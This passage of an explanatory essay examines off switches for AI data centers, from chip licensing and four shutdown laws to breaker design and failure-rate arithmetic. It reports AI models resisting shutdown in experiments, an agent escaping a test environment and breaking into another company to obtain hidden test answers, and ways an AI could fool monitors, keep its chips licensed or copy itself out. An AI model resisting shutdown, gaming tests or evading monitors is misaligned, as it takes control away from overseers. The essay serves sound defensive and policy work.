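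An AI system that took over a server could disable its front power button, and perhaps its management controller, but it couldn't sign a license without the private keys. It might not need the keys if the authorizer's own software renewed licenses automatically, and Petrie expects owners and regulators to automate much of the process. The chips would then keep running until someone noticed a problem and told that software to stop. An AI system that could deceive or take control of the software could keep its own chips licensed. The authorizer could instead have a person approve every renewal, though someone who approves the same request every day for years may stop checking it.

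## Laws and bills that require a way to shut AI down

A law that requires an off switch can specify the method, such as opening a breaker, or only the result. If it specifies only the result, most companies will probably choose a software stop, because it is cheaper and less disruptive than a power cut. The law also has to specify who may give the order to shut down.

Lawmakers in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Texas have written four quite different versions:

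| Text | What it requires | Who may order a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | The company must be able to stop its AI system, by any method | Secretary of homeland security | Introduced July 2026 |
| New clause 12 (UK) | Data centers must have equipment for obeying a shutdown order | A government minister | Never put to a vote |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | A "stop" button or similar procedure | The person overseeing the system | Law, but start date postponed |
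| Senate Bill 6 (Texas) | Equipment for disconnecting large sites from the grid | The grid operator | Law since June 2025 |

### Who the American bill covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Shortly before, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. At the start of August the bill was still at the introduction stage, which most bills never get past.

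The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A startup that spent $1 billion on a model but had few customers would be exempt, at least at first. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days after the bill becomes law, and then every year.

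It is unclear whether the bill covers a model a large company has built but not released. The definition refers to technology the company makes available to others, so the company could argue that an internal model doesn't count. That would be a serious gap, because an unreleased model may be more capable than anything on sale, and its developer may not have finished testing it.

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the OpenAI incident, but the bill would let the government order a shutdown only after a "covered incident". The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and GPT-5.6 Sol was in a test environment when it escaped. OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied, though the government could have replied that breaking into another company was not part of the test.

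### A stop that software could satisfy

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would need the technical ability to do four things:

- stop *inference*, which means running a trained model to produce answers or actions
- end users' access to the system
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

The bill doesn't define "shut down" or mention electricity, breakers or batteries. A company could probably comply by using a command in its fleet software. That would be enough to stop a faulty model that does nothing to prevent its own shutdown, and it wouldn't disrupt other customers' work on the same servers.

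But the bill's list of covered incidents also includes an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a shutdown mechanism. If a model had interfered with the fleet software, the company might have no other way to shut the machines down, because the bill doesn't require an independent path, one that shares no software, network or power source with the machines it stops.

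The department could partly fill this gap. It would have 180 days to publish standards for shutting down AI systems, and it could recommend a power cut. But those standards would be voluntary and could appear three months after the rule that requires companies to have the capability.

The bill also asks the department to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. None of these would work on copies that other people run. If a developer has published a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, anyone with suitable computers can keep using the model after the developer shuts down its servers.

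### An order from Homeland Security

The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown only after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.

Another kind of incident, a "loss-of-control scenario", doesn't require any deaths or damage, so the secretary could act before anyone was hurt. This would include an AI system pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

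The secretary would also have to learn of the incident, and a company would have 15 days to report it. That is far too long if a model is copying itself to other computers. The British bill that Sobel tried to amend, described below, requires an initial report of serious cyber incidents within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours.

After receiving an order, the company would have to carry out these steps as soon as practicable:

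1. Save the model's weights and its *telemetry*, the automatic records of what it has been doing.
2. Tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them.
3. Confirm to the department that it has carried out the order.

The department would then have to check, using an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. An inspection is by far the best of these if the AI system might have tampered with the records. A company could pass the others by showing that the model had stopped answering requests, even if a copy was still running somewhere the logs didn't cover.

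The bill is weaker on keeping the system off. It doesn't set a minimum length for a shutdown or name anyone who must approve a restart. Saving the weights is sensible because investigators may need them, but it could also let the company restart the model quickly.

A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For other violations the limit is $2 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the $20 million fine would be about 15 times its daily revenue of $1.4 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the fine than by stopping. The attorney general could also sue, and a court order would probably worry a company that size more than the fine.

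### Britain's last-resort clause

In June 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed adding a clause to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, which brings data centers under Britain's cybersecurity rules. New clause 12, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to shut down an AI system or the whole data center running it.

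The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defines this as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The AI system would also have had to be available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so a developer's private experiment would not have counted.

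Much of the clause is about preparation. Data centers used for AI would have had to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. The exercises may be the most valuable part, because OVH would probably have learned from a drill, before the Strasbourg fire, that its site had no single cut-off.

The clause doesn't specify whether the equipment should cut the power or stop the software. It allows officials to close premises and turn off systems themselves if they believe an operator is breaking the preparation rules. An operator would also have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening, which the American bill doesn't require.

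### The June debate

Sobel told the House of Commons on 16 June that ministers should have a "big red button" for emergencies, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. He expected the cost to be small because only a handful of data centers would need the equipment and some already had it. That estimate seems optimistic for sites with duplicate power feeds, generators and batteries.

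Melanie Ward, another Labour member, supported the clause, arguing that the government had to be able to switch off dangerous AI systems and currently could not. Both members assured the House that any operator who received an order could go straight to the High Court. The text is less clear, because it attaches that right to the officials' enforcement powers and doesn't mention it for the shutdown order itself.

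The technology minister replied that the bill already gave the government enough power. If a compromised network threatened national security, a minister could direct a regulated organization to "cease using and isolate an AI model". This is a software stop aimed at an organization that uses the model. A hospital trust, for example, could comply by disconnecting from the model while the data center kept running it for everyone else.

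Sobel asked for a meeting and did not push the clause to a vote.

### Why the government refused

In early September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*).

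The government's main reason was that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or another country developed a similar one, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. The headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, is a blunter version of the same objection. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI, understood the decision. He thought one country's switch would be unworkable without the cooperation of AI providers and the rest of the infrastructure, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026).

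A British switch alone may not be enough, because if a model runs in Virginia, a minister in London can at most block British users from reaching it. Chip licenses could in principle stop chips abroad, but the British government would need a share of the keys that sign the licenses.

This objection is weaker against new clause 12, which was mainly about data centers in Britain. Sobel pointed out that Greater London is Europe's largest data center market. If an AI system running there attacked hospitals or the electricity grid, stopping it would help even if similar systems were running in other countries. The government can reasonably doubt that this will happen often and still have reason to adopt an emergency power, since such powers are for rare events.

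On 19 October the government proposed an amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticizes it for giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Officials might learn from an inspection that a system was dangerous, but they would still need some other power to stop it.

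The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November. Four days later the bill was still going through Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### Europe's stop button

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one of the four texts that mentions a stop button. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button "or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

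"High-risk" refers mainly to how people use a system. The category includes AI that sorts job applications, assesses borrowers or helps run critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. A general-purpose model isn't high-risk just because it is powerful.

The button can be an icon on a screen. That is probably enough for an AI system that ranks job applicants, since the overseer can also ignore the ranking. The phrase "safe state" matters more for machinery and infrastructure, where stopping halfway through an action could hurt someone. For the same reason, a factory's emergency stop can keep the power on while a machine brakes.

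Article 14 gives the stop button to overseers whom the organization using the system has to appoint. They must have the necessary training and authority, so a hospital or bank can stop its own system without asking a government. They have no control over the same model when another organization uses it.

For general-purpose models, the Act instead lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A withdrawal takes the model off the European market but doesn't require anyone to turn off the computers running it.

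Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed in order to comply were not ready.

### Disconnecting data centers in Texas

Of the four laws, the one in Texas deals most directly with physical equipment, though it is meant to prevent blackouts as data centers strain the state's grid and has nothing to do with dangerous AI. Senate Bill 6 took effect in June 2025 and applies to new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more. A site that connects after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut its power during a *firm load shed*, when the grid is so short of power that utilities have to disconnect customers.

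The grid operator, ERCOT, decides when a shortage is that serious. It has no authority under this law to disconnect a site because of what its computers are doing.

If a site has backup power, its computers may all keep running after it is disconnected from the grid. Texas still counts the disconnection as a success, because it frees the electricity the site was using for homes and hospitals. Before disconnecting a site, ERCOT can direct large customers with backup generators to run them or reduce their demand.

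The same equipment could still help in an AI emergency, because staff who had disabled the generators could ask the utility to disconnect the feeds remotely. But an intruder who broke into the utility's control system might also be able to cut off a data center that was working properly.

The law leaves the detailed rules to the Public Utility Commission of Texas. A rule that also required disconnecting generators and batteries would go beyond the law's purpose and make it harder for the sites to withstand blackouts.

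### Who should hold the switch

The company running an AI system usually decides whether to stop it. The company knows the system best and can act within minutes, but it also loses money while the system is off. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the American bill, argues that companies with reliable shutdown controls will win over cautious customers, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. If he is right, many companies will build the controls even if no law requires them, but they might still hesitate to use them on their most profitable product.

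A government can overrule a reluctant company, but it could also misuse the power. The American bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario is worryingly broad. Chatbots often do things their developers didn't intend, and the definition sets no minimum level of harm. A secretary who wanted to punish a company for political reasons could probably find an incident that fits the definition, although the bill requires any action to be proportionate.

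US officials have already acted against AI models without a shutdown law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lieu's office says this shut the models down, while Ward told the Commons that the order barred access from outside the United States. Lieu's office calls using an export law awkward and says the bill would provide a clearer process. That is a fair argument for such a law, but it would be stronger if the bill defined loss of control more narrowly.

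The American and British texts both let the government act first and defend its decision later. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The secretary has five days to answer, and a request left unanswered counts as refused. The order stays in force throughout. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, those five days could cost about $275 million, and the bill offers no compensation if the order was a mistake. Britain's new clause 12 would have let the High Court award compensation. The minister would also have had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House.

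Suspending the order during an appeal would defeat its purpose in an emergency. It might be better to require a second person's consent beforehand, as in Petrie, where several regulators sign each chip license. The American bill requires the secretary to consult two other officials, but they can't veto the order. New clause 12 doesn't require the minister to consult anyone.

A shutdown could also hurt people unconnected to the emergency. Sobel, arguing for a switch, told the Commons that a 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which provides pathology services to the National Health Service, disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and cost at least £32.7 million. But a mistaken order to close a data center that hospitals rely on could do similar damage. The American bill deals with this risk better than the British clause, because it would have the department weigh the risk to critical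 infrastructure and consider moving essential services to a backup system.

Part of the same debate was about remote shutdowns that Britain does not control. Graeme Downie, another Labour member, warned that China makes more than 70% of the small modules that connect devices such as traffic lights and medical equipment to mobile networks, according to Hansard. The manufacturers can update the firmware remotely, so he feared that they could disable the devices in a crisis. He also gave an example of a useful remote shutdown. In 2022 Russian forces stole more than two dozen John Deere tractors in Ukraine, and the company locked them remotely. A farmer who had bought one of those tractors legally would also have had no say in whether the company locked it.

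## Designing an off switch for an AI data center

Among computers, industrial plants, chips and laws, no existing off switch does well on all four questions:

| | Can a person on the spot stop it without its software? | Does it stay off? | Can the person tell? | Who else can turn it on or off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | Yes, by unplugging it | While it is unplugged | Not from a dark screen | Anyone who can send a wake message or control the management engine |
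| Phone with a sealed battery | Not without opening the case | Mostly, but some radio chips may stay on | Hardly | Malware |
| Server | Yes, by pulling every power cord | While the cords are out | Not from its management controller alone | Anyone with access to the controller |
| Refinery or reactor | Yes, if the button's wires bypass the safety computers | Usually, until someone resets it | Yes, though not always which device worked | The automatic protection, or an intruder in it |
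| Whole data center | Yes, by stopping the grid feeds, generators and batteries | If staff lock the breakers open | Not from the grid meter alone | The utility, but only the grid feeds |
| AI chip that needs a license (proposed) | Only slowly, by blocking new licenses | Yes, until someone signs a new one | Not from a distance | Whoever holds the signing keys |
| Shutdown law | Most texts would accept a software stop | The US bill sets no minimum period | The US bill requires a check afterwards | A minister, a grid operator or an appointed overseer |

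A person who can reach all of a machine's energy sources can stop it, whatever its software does. This is easier with a desktop computer, which has one plug, than with a large data center, which has sources in several rooms and sometimes several buildings.

Stopping a machine and keeping it off often take different equipment. A data center could sensibly use circuit breakers to stop its chips at once and chip licenses to keep them off.

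The laws mostly settle who may order a shutdown. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, criticize US policy proposals for concentrating on that question and neglecting how anyone would carry out the order. They conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power quickly.

### What the switch might have to stop

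Staff may need to cut the power because of a fire, a fault or an intruder. The disputed case is an AI system that keeps doing harm after software commands fail to stop it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures whether models can exploit known software flaws. It had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, and the agent broke into Hugging Face to get the test's hidden answers. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes experts who disagree about whether the agent had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, thinks it did what it was asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, accepts the word for behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, but not in the sense of malicious goals. Neither describes the agent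 as trying to avoid being turned off.

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog. In 3 of 10 trials, the model acted to prevent a shutdown that a person had requested by pressing a physical button.

A larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026), gave 13 models a list of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Models obeyed that instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, and some still resisted up to 97% of the time.

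The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such results say much about catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but gives four reasons for caution about the math study:

- No model would have caused serious harm by carrying on.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- The trouble came largely from Grok 4, and the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance.
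- Clearer instructions can remove the behavior. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced it in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main goal. The resistance vanished when the researchers explained that complying with shutdown came first.

Thorstad also rejects the common theoretical argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to preserve itself. A system may have several goals, including respecting what people want. It may also treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that continuing would be harmful.

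This is a good reply to anyone who treats the math study as proof that AI systems will fight for survival. It is less reassuring to data center operators, who sometimes write unclear instructions and may not notice until an emergency. An off switch is worth having even if resistance comes only from confusion. Thorstad also objects that training models to accept shutdown can make them less useful. A circuit breaker avoids that problem because it doesn't change the model, though it requires equipment and testing and can cause accidental stops.

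### Where a power cut fits

AI companies rely first on software. According to Axios, an AI monitor at OpenAI reads an agent's written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic tested its monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time.

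Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in order of severity:

1. Detect the problem.
2. Disconnect the AI system from the network or revoke its passwords.
3. Have the developer shut down the model.
4. Have the data center's operator shut down the site.
5. Compel other companies to cut its network connections.
6. Disconnect the site from the grid.

Each step can fail. For example, revoking passwords doesn't help if the system has created accounts that nobody knows about. A capable AI system could also cause several failures at once by feeding its operators false monitoring data, so that nobody realizes anything is wrong.

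They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on known hardware. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it in rented space. The system breaks into hospitals and utilities, and the model's developer has no control over the adapted version. Colgan and colleagues call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop", partly because sites have their own backup power. An off switch inside the building would let the operator act before anyone had to ask the utility to cut the supply.

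### What the switch needs

Earlier failures suggest eight requirements:

1. **An independent path.** The button's wires should reach the breakers without passing through the servers, their management controllers or the building's control system.
2. **Fail-safe trips.** A broken wire should stop the machines, so that nobody discovers a dead button in an emergency.
3. **Disconnection of stored energy.** Batteries in the racks can keep the chips running for minutes after the breakers open.
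4. **A lock against restart.** One person should be able to stop the machines, but restarting them should take two people with separate keys.
5. **A meter outside the machines' control.** It should measure power at the racks, because batteries can run them while the grid meter reads zero.
6. **Doors that open without the network.** Staff need a mechanical key to the room with the switch, and the key has to be in the building.
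7. **Staff who are allowed to act.** The shift supervisor should not need an executive's permission or fear dismissal for an honest mistake.
8. **Live tests.** Staff should open the real breakers, and test each device separately so that one can't hide another's failure.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a useful model for the staff's instructions. Like a fail-safe wire, it makes stopping the default, so indecision doesn't leave the system running. A written rule would also make it easier for staff to ignore an AI system if it tried to persuade them that everything is fine.

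### How likely is every breaker to open?

A breaker that has jammed closed looks the same as a working one until somebody tries to open it. Suppose breakers jam at a rate *L* of 0.000001 per hour, or about once in 114 years each, and staff test them every *T* = 8,760 hours, which is once a year. Just after a test, the chance that a breaker has jammed is practically zero. Just before the next test, it is about *LT*, or 0.876%. An emergency could come at any time in between, so the average chance that the breaker will fail is:

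*LT* ÷ 2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.00438, or about 0.44%

That seems low, but a site may have 100 feeds that all have to open. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one breaker stays closed is:

1 − (1 − 0.00438)<sup>100</sup> = about 36%

The usual remedy is to put two devices in series on each feed. If they never failed for the same reason, both would very rarely fail together. But suppose 5% of failures have a shared cause, such as the wrong lubricant, that disables both. The chance of losing both devices on a feed then has two parts:

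- Shared causes contribute 5% of 0.438%, or about 0.022%.
- Separate failures contribute (0.95 × *LT*)² ÷ 3, or about 0.002%. The division by three averages the risk over the year, because both devices become less certain together as the next test approaches.

The total is about 0.024% per feed and 2.4% for the site. Shared causes account for nine-tenths of it, so a third identical device would hardly help. Testing every month makes a bigger difference:

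| | Chance that one feed stays live | Chance that at least one of 100 stays live |
|---|---|---|
| One device, tested yearly | 0.44% | 36% |
| One device, tested monthly | 0.037% | 3.6% |
| Two devices, tested yearly | 0.024% | 2.4% |
| Two devices, tested monthly | 0.0018% | 0.18% |

The failure rate and the 5% share in this example are assumptions, and a real site would need to use its own records. The Star's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (2026) reports that rapid swings in demand are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems far sooner than expected. If similar wear made breakers jam ten times as often, a site with single devices and yearly tests would almost certainly have at least one stuck breaker.

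If one breaker stuck, the shutdown would still cut 99 of the 100 feeds. Someone would need a meter to find the stuck breaker, but could then open it by hand.

### Shared firmware and an intruder

These calculations assume that failures happen by accident at random times, but an intruder can choose when to cause them. If both devices on every feed run the same firmware, an intruder who finds one flaw in it may be able to hold all 200 devices closed at once. The shared cause would then account for effectively all failures, rather than 5% of them.

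Suppose there is a 10% chance that an intruder has found such a flaw. The chance that the shutdown fails is then at least 10%, however many devices the owner adds. With two devices per feed and yearly tests, the chance of failure is about 12%, nearly all of it due to the flaw. Monthly tests would barely reduce it, because malware could let every test succeed and block only the real shutdown.

The owner can get around this by making at least one device on each feed purely electrical. An intruder could then disable only the device with firmware. With only the other device to rely on, the site's chance of failing to shut off would be 36% with yearly tests or 3.6% with monthly ones. Making both devices purely electrical, but of different designs, avoids losing the backup.

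### One hall

A hall with 50 racks that each draw up to 227 kW can draw about 11 megawatts. If each rack has duplicate A and B feeds, the hall has 100 feeds.

Each power feed to the racks passes through a circuit breaker and then a contactor from a different maker. An undervoltage release opens the breaker when its voltage drops, and a spring opens the contactor when its coil loses current. Both are downstream of the site's generators and central batteries, so opening either one cuts the feed even if those sources keep running. *Power First* (Vincent, 2026) describes developers making on-site generation permanent, which makes this placement more important.

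The trip circuit has two loops of wire, one that holds the breakers closed and one that holds the contactors closed. Each loop has a small battery-backed supply, so a dip in grid voltage doesn't shut down the hall. The loops aren't connected to any computer that could energize them. A security system could have a contact that breaks the loops, since the worst it could do is shut down the hall, but it should have no way to close them.

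Each exit has a red latching button under a lift-up cover, and a locked control room outside the hall has another. The buttons are in series, so pressing any one breaks both loops. The loops stay open until someone resets the button. Two padlocks then hold the breakers open, and two people have to agree to remove them.

**Battery disconnects.** The batteries in each rack connect to its busbar through another contactor, which opens with the loops. The battery's own controller would not be enough to disconnect it, because that controller is a computer and may be busy all the time. *Rethinking battery roles in AI data centres* (Raggi, 2026), a trade article by a manager at the equipment maker Vertiv, describes using backup batteries to absorb swings in demand from AI training, which can go from near idle to full load in milliseconds. If a contactor sticks closed, the rack stops when its battery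 runs out, so one contactor per rack is probably enough. *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint* (Vincent, 2026) reports that NVIDIA now sets technical requirements for batteries and liquid cooling at AI sites. NVIDIA could add a wired disconnect to these requirements.

The loops also cut power to the network equipment that links the hall to the outside world, so an AI system can't use a few minutes of leftover battery power to copy itself elsewhere.

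**Meters.** A needle voltmeter on each busbar shows whether the rack has power. It contains no software, but it can break, so staff should check it against a live source before they trust a reading of zero.

The cooling pumps have their own power supply and keep running after the racks are switched off. The chips no longer need cooling, but racks elsewhere in the hall may. The water temperature also gives staff a second way to check that the racks are off. A 227 kW rack heats about 5.4 liters of water per second by 10°C. In the combined flow from all 50 racks, one running rack would raise the temperature by only 0.2°C, so each rack needs its own thermometer. In a fire, the separate disconnect described in the electrical code would also stop the ventilation.

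The hall has five zones of ten racks, each with its own loops and button. The main buttons cut power to all five. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) points out that shutting down a system can be difficult when it is doing a critical task, such as driving, that something else has to take over. An operator could therefore put a hospital's work in one zone and experimental models in another. The zones would also need separate networks, or an AI system might move its work to another zone.

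Duplicate power feeds make a data center hard to stop, but they also let staff test parts of the off switch without shutting down the racks. Staff can open the A feed's breaker and contactor one at a time while the B feed carries the rack, then swap, which makes monthly tests practical. They would still need to press a main button at least once a year, because the monthly tests don't show that the button works or that the batteries disconnect with everything else.

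### Why nobody should have to hold the button down

Requiring people to hold a button for several seconds prevents accidental presses, but it can keep them from switching a machine off in an emergency. On 28 August 2009 a Lexus ES 350 sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing four people. The driver had been a California highway patrol officer for 19 years. A floor mat had apparently trapped the accelerator. The car had a button instead of a key. Pressing it stopped the engine at once when the car was parked, but the driver had to hold it for up to three seconds when the car was moving, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011), a proposal from the US car-safety regulator, NHTSA. Nothing on the dashboard mentioned this. The car would have traveled 528 feet in three seconds, or 120 miles per hour, according to the Los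 Angeles Times' *Toyota’s runaway-car worries may not stop at floor mats*.

The regulator had heard about the problem two years earlier. NHTSA (2007) recorded that some Lexus drivers had pressed the button without effect when their cars sped up, apparently because they didn't know they had to hold it for three seconds. In July 2007 a driver who didn't know about the hold pressed the button several times in a runaway Toyota Camry before a crash that killed someone in another car.

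NASA engineers who studied these cars understood that Toyota had added the delay to keep a driver or passenger from turning the engine off by accident on the road. But in an emergency, people usually do what has always worked, which is to press the button briefly. In a moving Toyota, a brief press did not turn the engine off, however often they repeated it.

In 2011 NHTSA proposed that the button for stopping a car's engine work the same way whether the car was moving or parked. Drivers would have to hold it for half a second, and the engine would have to stop within one second of the first touch. An industry guideline allowed a hold of up to two seconds in a moving car. NHTSA acknowledged that its evidence came largely from owners' complaints, most of them uninvestigated, but the change would mainly have required new software and would have cost little.

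Someone who taps a button in a panic may not hold it for even half a second, so the data center's button should need no hold at all. A lift-up cover prevents accidental presses just as well, and people can see it, whereas they have to remember a hold time. The button should also do the same thing in a drill as in an emergency. Personal computers have the same problem as the Lexus because short and long presses do different things, though Intel's overheating signal, THERMTRIP#, triggers a shutdown without anyone pressing a button.

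### Accidents and sabotage

Fail-safe equipment will sometimes stop healthy machines. If each of the 200 devices on the feeds opened by mistake as rarely as it jams in the example, the hall would have one or two false openings a year. Each would cut one of a rack's two feeds, and the rack would keep running on the other. A break in a loop, however, would stop a whole zone. Careful wiring can make such breaks rare, but the owner should expect one eventually and have software that saves work regularly.

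A saboteur could also press the button, but would have to get into the building and could stop only one hall. Someone with a stolen chip-license key or fleet-software password could stop machines in many places from another country. Someone could instead disable the buttons by bridging the loops. Sealed cable ducts would make this harder, and a test from the main button should reveal the bridge.

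Rosenfeld (2026), in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, would remove human choice by installing mechanical breakers, unconnected to the internet, that trip automatically in an emergency. The hardware is similar to the hall's, but a mechanical breaker can respond only to something physical, such as too much current. An AI system hacking a hospital may draw the same current as one writing advertisements, so a person or program still has to recognize the emergency.

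### Are breakers or certified software already enough?

If a data hall already has breakers and an emergency power-off button, and has no batteries in its racks, the owner may need to add little besides locks, meters and tests. Without the button, one person taking 30 seconds per breaker would need 50 minutes to open 100 of them. Batteries in the racks would delay the shutdown further.

Certified safety software can stop individual racks within seconds and save their work first, so an operator should probably use it for every stop except a last resort. It is a poor last resort because an intruder may get into it, as the Triton attackers did. The wired circuit costs more, but it only has to do one thing, and an electrician can check it with a meter.

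### An AI system in many buildings

The design stops one hall. If an AI system runs in 20 such halls, each with a 2.4% chance of leaving a feed live, there is about a 38% chance that at least one hall will still have power. Staff at all 20 would also have to act at nearly the same time. Colgan and colleagues add that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run a copy are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those that could train it.

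In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) say that shutting down an AI system is technically relatively straightforward as long as it stays in data centers. They are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread to personal computers, and they list turning off parts of the electrical grid as one option to research. Vermeer (2025), writing for the research organization RAND, concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI system that has spread around the world. Vermeer recommends international planning before a crisis, because one country acting alone at short notice would run serious risks and probably fail.

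*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, it recommends investing beforehand in making society harder for an AI system to attack. An off switch in one data hall can't stop a system that has already copied itself to places nobody can find.

An off switch can help before a model has been copied out of the data center, but copying a large model over a fast connection may take only a minute or two. Staff who wait until they are certain may be too late, so they will have to press the button on weaker evidence than they would like, and some of those presses will be mistakes. Separately switched zones make this easier to accept, because a supervisor who isn't sure can stop ten racks instead of fifty.
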